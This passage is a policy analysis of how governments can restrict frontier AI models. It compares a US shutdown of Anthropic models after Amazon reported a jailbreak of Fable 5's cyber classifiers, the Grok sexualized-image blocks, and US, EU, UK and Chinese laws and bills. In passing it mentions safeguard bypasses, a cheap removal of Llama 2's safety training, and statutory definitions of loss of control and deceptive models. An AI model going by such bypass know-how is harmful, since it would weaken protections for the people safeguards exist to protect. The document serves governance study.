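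| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | Took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images made over 11 days and classified them with an AI tool | About 3 million sexualized images, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children |

Sampling error hardly affects the 3 million figure. About 65 percent of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualized, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only about 100 sampled images, and chance alone could move it by about 20 percent either way.

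Definitions matter more, because the center counted realistic pictures of people in swimwear as sexualized, and an adult may have asked for such a picture of herself. None of the three estimates shows how many images involved people who had not consented, but if even a small share did, tens of thousands of people could have been victims. The center published its estimate on January 22, after both governments had imposed their blocks, so neither relied on it.

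Indonesia's communications ministry cited a 2020 regulation that forbids online services from containing or helping spread prohibited content, and lets the ministry block those that do. It also summoned X to explain itself. Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, first sent notices to X and xAI on January 3 and January 8 demanding effective safeguards. It blocked Grok after concluding that the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. Malaysian law makes it an offence to send obscene or grossly offensive material over a network, and network operators must help the regulator prevent such offences.

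Malaysia therefore gave the company two written warnings and about a week, while Anthropic got a few hours. The Malaysian regulator could also specify the problem, because the evidence was public and the harm had already happened.

Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok conditionally. X had limited the image feature to paying users and then said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23, after its regulator was satisfied with the new safeguards, and said it would keep monitoring. Indonesia lifted its block on February 1, after X sent a letter listing its measures, and warned that it would block Grok again if the violations continued. Neither government published a test that the safeguards had to pass.

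The blocks covered the whole chatbot, although the misuse involved one feature. They were also easy to get around with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. A block by internet providers can make misuse less convenient within one country, but only xAI could remove the ability from the chatbot.

The EU responded to the same misuse by opening an investigation under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, because its enforcement powers under the AI Act were still months away. According to Euronews (2026), the Commission had already asked X how it assessed the risks and ordered it to keep documents about Grok. X could face a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. During the investigation, X could defend itself and Grok stayed available in the EU, which exposed Europeans to further misuse.

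### California and New York

American state laws on safety reports give officials no power to withdraw a model. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

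Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers only a few situations, such as loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Amazon's jailbreak, which caused no known harm, would not have qualified.

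The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report, makes a false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. A jailbreak could therefore matter indirectly, by revealing that a company had not run tests it promised to run, but the statutory penalty would still be financial.

New York came closer to creating a power to withdraw models. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial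 regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The ban would have been difficult to apply because the bill left judges to decide which risks were unreasonable. Without the ban, officials in both states can collect worrying reports and penalize false reports, but they have to persuade the developer or the federal government to do anything about the model.

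### Britain and China

UK AISI can't restrict a model, and the laws that British ministers and regulators could use instead are poorly suited to restricting one. Export controls cover listed military and dual-use technology, and investment law lets ministers block or undo acquisitions.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act comes closest to linking safety findings to restrictions. It lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, ask a court to order internet providers to block a service that has breached its duties under the Act. Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026. But the Act concerns illegal and harmful content, so a finding that a model is good at hacking would not by itself justify blocking it.

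China connects test results to access more directly than the other jurisdictions do. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. A national standard sets pass marks. For example, the service must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

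A developer can run this test before launch and know whether its model will pass, which no American developer could do in June. The second pass mark also discourages companies from making a model safe by having it refuse almost everything. But the test mostly concerns what the model says, including political content the government bans, so a model could pass and still be able to break into a bank's computer systems.

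In China, a provider that discovers illegal output after launch must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. Regulators can order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. A company can respond before it is penalized and then seek administrative review or sue, but it has little reason to sue if it needs the same regulator's approval for its next model.

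### The systems compared

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Who verifies | Threshold for restricting a model | Right to reply | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ordinary route | Alert, complaint or the AI Office's own inquiry | AI Office or experts it appoints | "Necessary and appropriate" | At least 10 working days, before the measure | EU courts |
| EU, urgent route | Risk of serious damage | AI Office, provisionally | Apparent breach of the AI Act | May come afterwards | EU courts |
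| Indonesia (Grok) | Observed misuse | Communications ministry | Prohibited content | Ministry summoned X | Administrative courts |
| Malaysia (Grok) | Observed misuse | Communications regulator | Inadequate answer to two notices | Written replies before the block | Judicial review |
| California | Missing or false report, or a broken framework | Attorney general | No power to withdraw | In court | State courts |
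| New York, from 2027 | Missing or false report | State oversight office and attorney general | No power to withdraw | In court | State courts |
| UK | Test by UK AISI | UK AISI | No power to withdraw on a test result | Informal | Nothing to appeal |
| China | Test before launch, or illegal output later | Provider's assessment, then regulators | Failed assessment; later, a serious case or refusal to correct | Before a penalty | Administrative review or court |
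| US, June directive | Amazon's report | NSA, according to a White House official | "Unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use | Phone calls on the day | Very limited |

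## What should a government have to show before it restricts a model?

The American standard in June, an "unacceptable risk", doesn't specify how much evidence officials need. That should depend on a restriction's benefits and harms, since officials can act on weaker evidence when a mistake would do little harm. The June shutdown gives some idea of both, although many of the figures people quote about it measure something else.

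### What the shutdown gained and cost

The clearest benefit of the shutdown was that nobody could use Amazon's bypass on Fable 5 for eighteen days, while Anthropic built its new classifier and government testers examined it. But Anthropic could have built the classifier with the model still online, so the shutdown itself only kept attackers out in the meantime. No public evidence shows that it stopped an attack.

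How much the shutdown hindered attackers depends on what else they could use. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, concedes that an export control can add "friction and time". But he cites a UK AISI test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step attack in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in three. That difference could easily be chance. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, however, so the shutdown may have denied attackers more than those scores suggest.

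Defenders also lost access to the models. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, whose Firefox team fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) adds that the internet company Cloudflare tested Mythos on its own live code. The model could link several minor bugs and write code to check whether an attacker could exploit them.

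These examples show what defenders can do with such models, but they don't establish what defenders missed in June. Defenders may have lost less in finding flaws than in fixing them. By late May, according to Krikorian, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs in 281 open-source projects, and only 97 had patches. Maintainers with that backlog can manage for eighteen days without new reports, but they could use help with the patches.

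Every customer lost access, but no one has published a total for what it cost them. No court tested Legion's claim that the shutdown threatened its survival.

Commentary about allies is mostly prediction. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, expects in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some countries may prefer weaker domestic models, or open ones that come largely from China, to American models they could lose at any time. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, gives a similar warning. Both predictions are plausible, but neither Froman nor CEPA names a government that has changed suppliers because of the order.

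Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say a shift towards open models is already under way. They cite Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, and the Japanese lab Sakana, which advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". These companies saw a marketing opportunity, but they must have done most of the work on their models before June 12.

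Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. They were writing on July 1, so nearly all of that growth came before the order could have had any effect. To measure the order's effect, someone would have to compare growth after June 12 with the earlier trend.

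### Acting early or waiting for proof

The argument for acting early starts from the difference between the two possible mistakes. Stolen medical records stay stolen, and an attack on a hospital can kill people, while a company can switch a model back on. An official therefore doesn't need to be sure that a bypass is dangerous. Suppose that *p* is the probability that it gives attackers serious new abilities, *B* is the harm that a restriction would prevent if it does, and *C* is what the restriction costs. Restricting the model makes sense if:

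p × B > C

If the preventable harm is twenty times the cost, a probability above 5 percent is enough.

Capability gain matters so much under the same rule because a restriction prevents little harm if attackers can do nearly the same work with another model, even when the bypass is real. If the preventable harm is only twice the cost of the restriction, the official would need a probability above 50 percent to justify restricting the model.

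Two good arguments support requiring a validated capability gain before any restriction. The first is that *B* is a guess, so an official who imagines a bad enough attack can justify restricting any model on almost no evidence. The second is that a shutdown isn't always the cautious choice. If a hospital loses its best tool and misses a flaw as a result, that can also lead to irreversible harm. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, argues that the United States hurts its own security if operators of its allies' critical infrastructure can't use the best defensive tools.

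But a strict rule of this kind would leave officials unable to act while somebody ran the tests. Testing a claim like Amazon's might take a weekend, but testing an unfamiliar kind of attack might take weeks, during which a criminal group could use the bypass.

### How long and how wide

Officials can avoid much of this conflict by having the first order last only a few days. They could issue it based on a credible report, test the report while the order is in force, and extend the order only if they find better evidence.

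Suppose officials start with a 10 percent probability that the bypass is dangerous, and a restriction is justified only if that probability is at least 5 percent. They run a test that would detect a real danger 80 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2 percent (0.02 ÷ 0.92), and they should lift the order. The numbers are invented, but they show how a reasonable order can become unreasonable within days. Automatic expiry also gives officials a reason to run the test, because they could otherwise keep the order in force by not testing.

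An order can also be limited to what the evidence covers. A bypass of Fable 5's cyber classifiers is a reason to limit what Fable 5 does with code, but not to stop people using it for translation, and it provides little evidence about Mythos 5. Anthropic was already sending blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so officials could have asked it to send all security work to that model until it had repaired the classifiers. Programmers would have had a worse product for a while, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

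Proof that the bypass allowed Mythos-level hacking would have justified taking the public version offline while vetted organisations kept their access. Officials should need evidence about the vetted organisations themselves before cutting them off too, for example that one had let a hostile group use its account.

### Rasser's proposal

Rasser would write rules like these into law. He proposes a new agency that would rely on CAISI for technical work but have fixed leadership terms and protected funding. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to verify it and could then impose a temporary order. Independent evaluators would validate the finding, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and the order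 would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

Rasser also sets out four levels of response:

1. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer patches the flaw and monitors use.
2. For a moderate gain to people who misuse the model, the developer may keep offering it under conditions, with narrower access and more logging.
3. For a high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass, the agency imposes temporary restrictions and requires a repair.
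4. For an acute national security threat, the agency issues an emergency order and starts a classified review.

Developers probe their own models for months, but Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough for the agency to check one specific claim against results it already had from the review before release. This is convincing for a report like Amazon's, which testers could check by running the same prompts, but less convincing for a danger that nobody thought to test for before release.

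Applied to June, with the clock starting on the day of the letter, the rules would have worked roughly like this:

| Date | What happened | Under Rasser's rules |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models | The agency would already have reviewed them |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive told Bessent about the bypass | Bessent would have passed the report to the agency |
| June 12 | Officials phoned Amodei, and Lutnick sent his letter | The 72-hour review would have begun, with both models online |
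| June 13–14 | The two sides argued in public about a report few people had read | Testers would have rerun Amazon's prompts and tried harder tasks |
| June 15 | Technical talks began | The agency would have given its judgment and chosen a remedy |
| June 16–25 | Talks stalled, and Anthropic reworked its repair | Outside evaluators would have checked the finding |
| June 26 | Selected organisations got Mythos 5 back | They would probably never have lost it |
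| June 30 | Lutnick lifted the controls | The agency would still have had about two weeks to write its determination |
| July 15 | Fable 5 had been back for two weeks | Any order without a written determination would have lapsed |

The 30-day deadline would not have helped Anthropic, because the shutdown lasted less than 30 days. The useful part of the plan is the first 72 hours, when someone would have had to test the claim before switching anything off. But if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers would have had the whole weekend to use it.

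The outcome would also have depended heavily on which level the agency chose. Anthropic would have argued for the first, a patch and monitoring. Officials would have argued for the third, since Mythos-level hacking is a high-risk capability and Amazon had bypassed its safeguards. If any bypass counts, every frontier model with a sensitive ability may fit the third level. The rule would work better if the agency had to show that the bypass gave access to the high-risk capability. Rasser also doesn't say when the developer would see the evidence, which was one of Anthropic's main complaints.

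### A power to block releases

According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Amodei published an essay in June, a few days before the order, that reversed Anthropic's earlier position and endorsed binding tests before release, similar to drug approval, with a government power to block unsafe models. They write that the administration then used exactly that authority on Anthropic. But no such authority existed. Commerce used trade law against a model already on sale, and published no test result.

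So Amodei could ask for a blocking power and still object to the June order without contradicting himself. CEPA quotes Anthropic as saying that it wanted a process "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in mandatory tests, because a large developer can afford them more easily than a small rival.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan dated June 2, relied on reports, audits and fines. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's part on frontier models into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which adds an emergency power for the Commerce secretary.

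| | Amodei's call | AI Kill Switch Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that fails tests before release | An incident, such as loss of control or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million in damage | A failed safeguard, loss of control or stolen weights, which the developer must report | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
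| Evidence required | Test results, with no stated threshold in Graylin and Rosenwasser's account | A determination that the incident has occurred | Not applicable, as the draft has no section on emergency orders | A preliminary determination, then a written finding with its factual basis |
| Who decides | The government | Homeland Security secretary, through the director of CISA | CAISI's director receives the reports | Commerce secretary |
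| Deadline | None described | None for the order | 15 days for the developer's report | 45 days for a first order, then renewable orders of 90 days |
| Appeal | None described | Reconsideration within 5 days, then the D.C. Circuit | Courts, in cases about fines | Hearing decided within 30 days; courts after a final order |
| Status | An essay | In House committee | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In House committee |

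### The bills and the June case

The Kill Switch Act would not have covered Amazon's finding. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text lets officials act only after an incident, and structured testing doesn't count as one. If a criminal used the bypass, officials might call that a loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

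The Kill Switch Act might also miss new models. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5 was three days old, so it had earned nothing in that year. Whether the Act would apply depends on whether "such technology" means one model or a whole product line, which Homeland Security could settle by rule. The bill's other main requirement is that companies keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes a supporter who says that no current law guarantees this, though Anthropic plainly had the ability in June.

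The Great American AI Act draft would have required Anthropic to report the bypass by about June 26, because it counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident. Read literally, the clause also covers every minor jailbreak, so officials would have had to find the serious reports among many trivial ones. Obernolte and Trahan dropped the clause from the FRONTIER Act. They also added cyber weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk, which in the draft had listed only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

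The FRONTIER Act allows an emergency order only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The published accounts of Amazon's finding fall far short of that threshold. To meet it, the government would have had to argue that the bypass gave users access to the rest of Mythos's abilities. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that officials would therefore learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones.

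Anthropic's comparison with other models might count for less under this bill than it did in public debate. The bill excludes risks from information that people can already get, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". GPT-5.5 is a foundation model, so its ability to find the same flaws wouldn't qualify. This limit may be meant to stop developers from justifying each dangerous model by pointing to the previous one. Anthropic could still cite another part of the definition, which covers only help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and argue that anyone can get this help from GPT-5.5.

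The bill would have improved the procedure. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, state what would end the order, and name any repair that would remove the risk. He would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait. At a hearing, he would have had to hand over everything he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

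The protection in court is much weaker. Except for constitutional claims, no judge could review a first order until Commerce had issued a final one. An order served on June 12 could have lasted until July 27 without such review, a period that covers the whole June shutdown. The secretary would also choose the hearing officer. A court could set aside a final order as arbitrary, which is more than the export statute allows.

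According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers "any action" with that purpose or effect, so it might apply to an informal request like the one to OpenAI. But an official could try to avoid it by giving a different reason. In June, Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a court would have to decide whether that was essentially the same danger.

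### Prospects after the November elections

Neither bill has left committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act is with the Homeland Security Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in Energy and Commerce. Both will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

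Lieu wants his bill passed before then. On November 18, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, and they take control of the House in January. With only a few weeks left, the bill looks unlikely to pass this year, but his new position should help it in 2027. President Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to vote to override his veto.

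The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about state law, not emergency orders. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own duties on risk reports, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws and replace only weaker ones. The revised text has not appeared. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further. The revision may win over Democrats like him but lose Republicans and companies who supported the bill because it promised one national standard.

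Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Public opinion probably helps all of these efforts. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a September poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause.

### Capture and political misuse

Critics of a new agency fear that the industry would control it. Rasser replies that the June order, which began with Amazon's private report, was already a case of capture. He would add rules on conflicts of interest, several competing evaluators, public funding instead of industry fees, and an expiry date for the agency unless Congress renewed it. These are good safeguards, but he goes too far in claiming that any such agency would carry strictly less risk than the present system. A permanent agency that reviews every model gives companies many more chances to influence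 decisions than a single emergency does.

The FRONTIER Act has a related weakness. The largest developers would each hire a licensed verification organisation, which would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. A verifier that wants to keep its client may hesitate to make that referral. Under the bill, people harmed by a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its license.

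Political misuse is harder to prevent. The FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the same cabinet post that issued the June letter. The secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security and have to consult that official, but could ignore the advice. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes how little the bill does to set up the office.

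Klaassen and Frazier object more broadly that proposals for kill switches don't make clear who may use the switches, on what, and when. The Kill Switch Act is clear about who decides, but its definition of loss of control doesn't require any harm, so an administration hostile to a developer could apply it to almost any strange behavior by the developer's model. The bill requires a proportionate response, which a court could enforce, but the order would stay in force during the appeal unless the court suspended it.

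Rasser proposes fixed terms for an agency's leaders, which would help only if a president could not dismiss them early. Public written findings are probably a better protection, because outsiders could use them to compare how officials treat two companies with similar test results.

### Delay and classified evidence

A 30-day review of every frontier model would delay defenders as well as attackers. Rasser thinks that most of the 30 days would overlap with tests developers already run, and that companies can plan for a known delay but not for a sudden shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that more than 700 generative models had completed China's mandatory filing by the end of 2025, which suggests that an industry can move quickly even with review before release. The comparison is imperfect, because testing a model's hacking ability takes more work than assessing its output, as China does.

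Officials may also hold evidence they can't publish. Rasser would require an unclassified finding in every case, alongside any classified assessment. The FRONTIER Act allows a classified annex in reports to Congress, but its clause on hearings makes the secretary give the developer "all information" behind the order, with no exception for secrets. Officials might then leave their best evidence out of the case or ask Congress for an exception. They could instead show the technical part of the evidence to a few of the developer's engineers who have security clearances.

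### Published weights

All of these proposals work best on hosted models, since a developer can't recall or repair weights that people have downloaded. People can also cheaply remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. A good test result for the original model is therefore weak evidence that the altered copies people run are safe.

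The case for acting on incomplete evidence is therefore strongest just before a developer publishes a model's weights. Toh and Jain would keep the most capable models off public download sites, while leaving small models for education open to everyone. Independent bodies, such as national safety institutes, would decide which tier a model belonged in. Their proposal would prevent some irreversible mistakes, but would also take the strongest models away from researchers and small companies that need to run them privately.

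The two bills treat downloadable models differently. The Kill Switch Act covers models that companies offer through a hosted service or something similar, so it generally wouldn't cover free downloads. The FRONTIER Act counts making a model available for copying as deployment, so the secretary could stop an American developer from publishing weights. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly acted with them, not a stranger who had already downloaded a copy.

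Neither bill gives officials a practical way to stop a Chinese lab from publishing a comparable model. If a lab publishes one, continuing to restrict an American hosted model does little to hinder attackers and still keeps defenders from using it. Officials who want to renew an order should therefore have to check whether the original flaw remains and test the restricted model against the best open models available that day.
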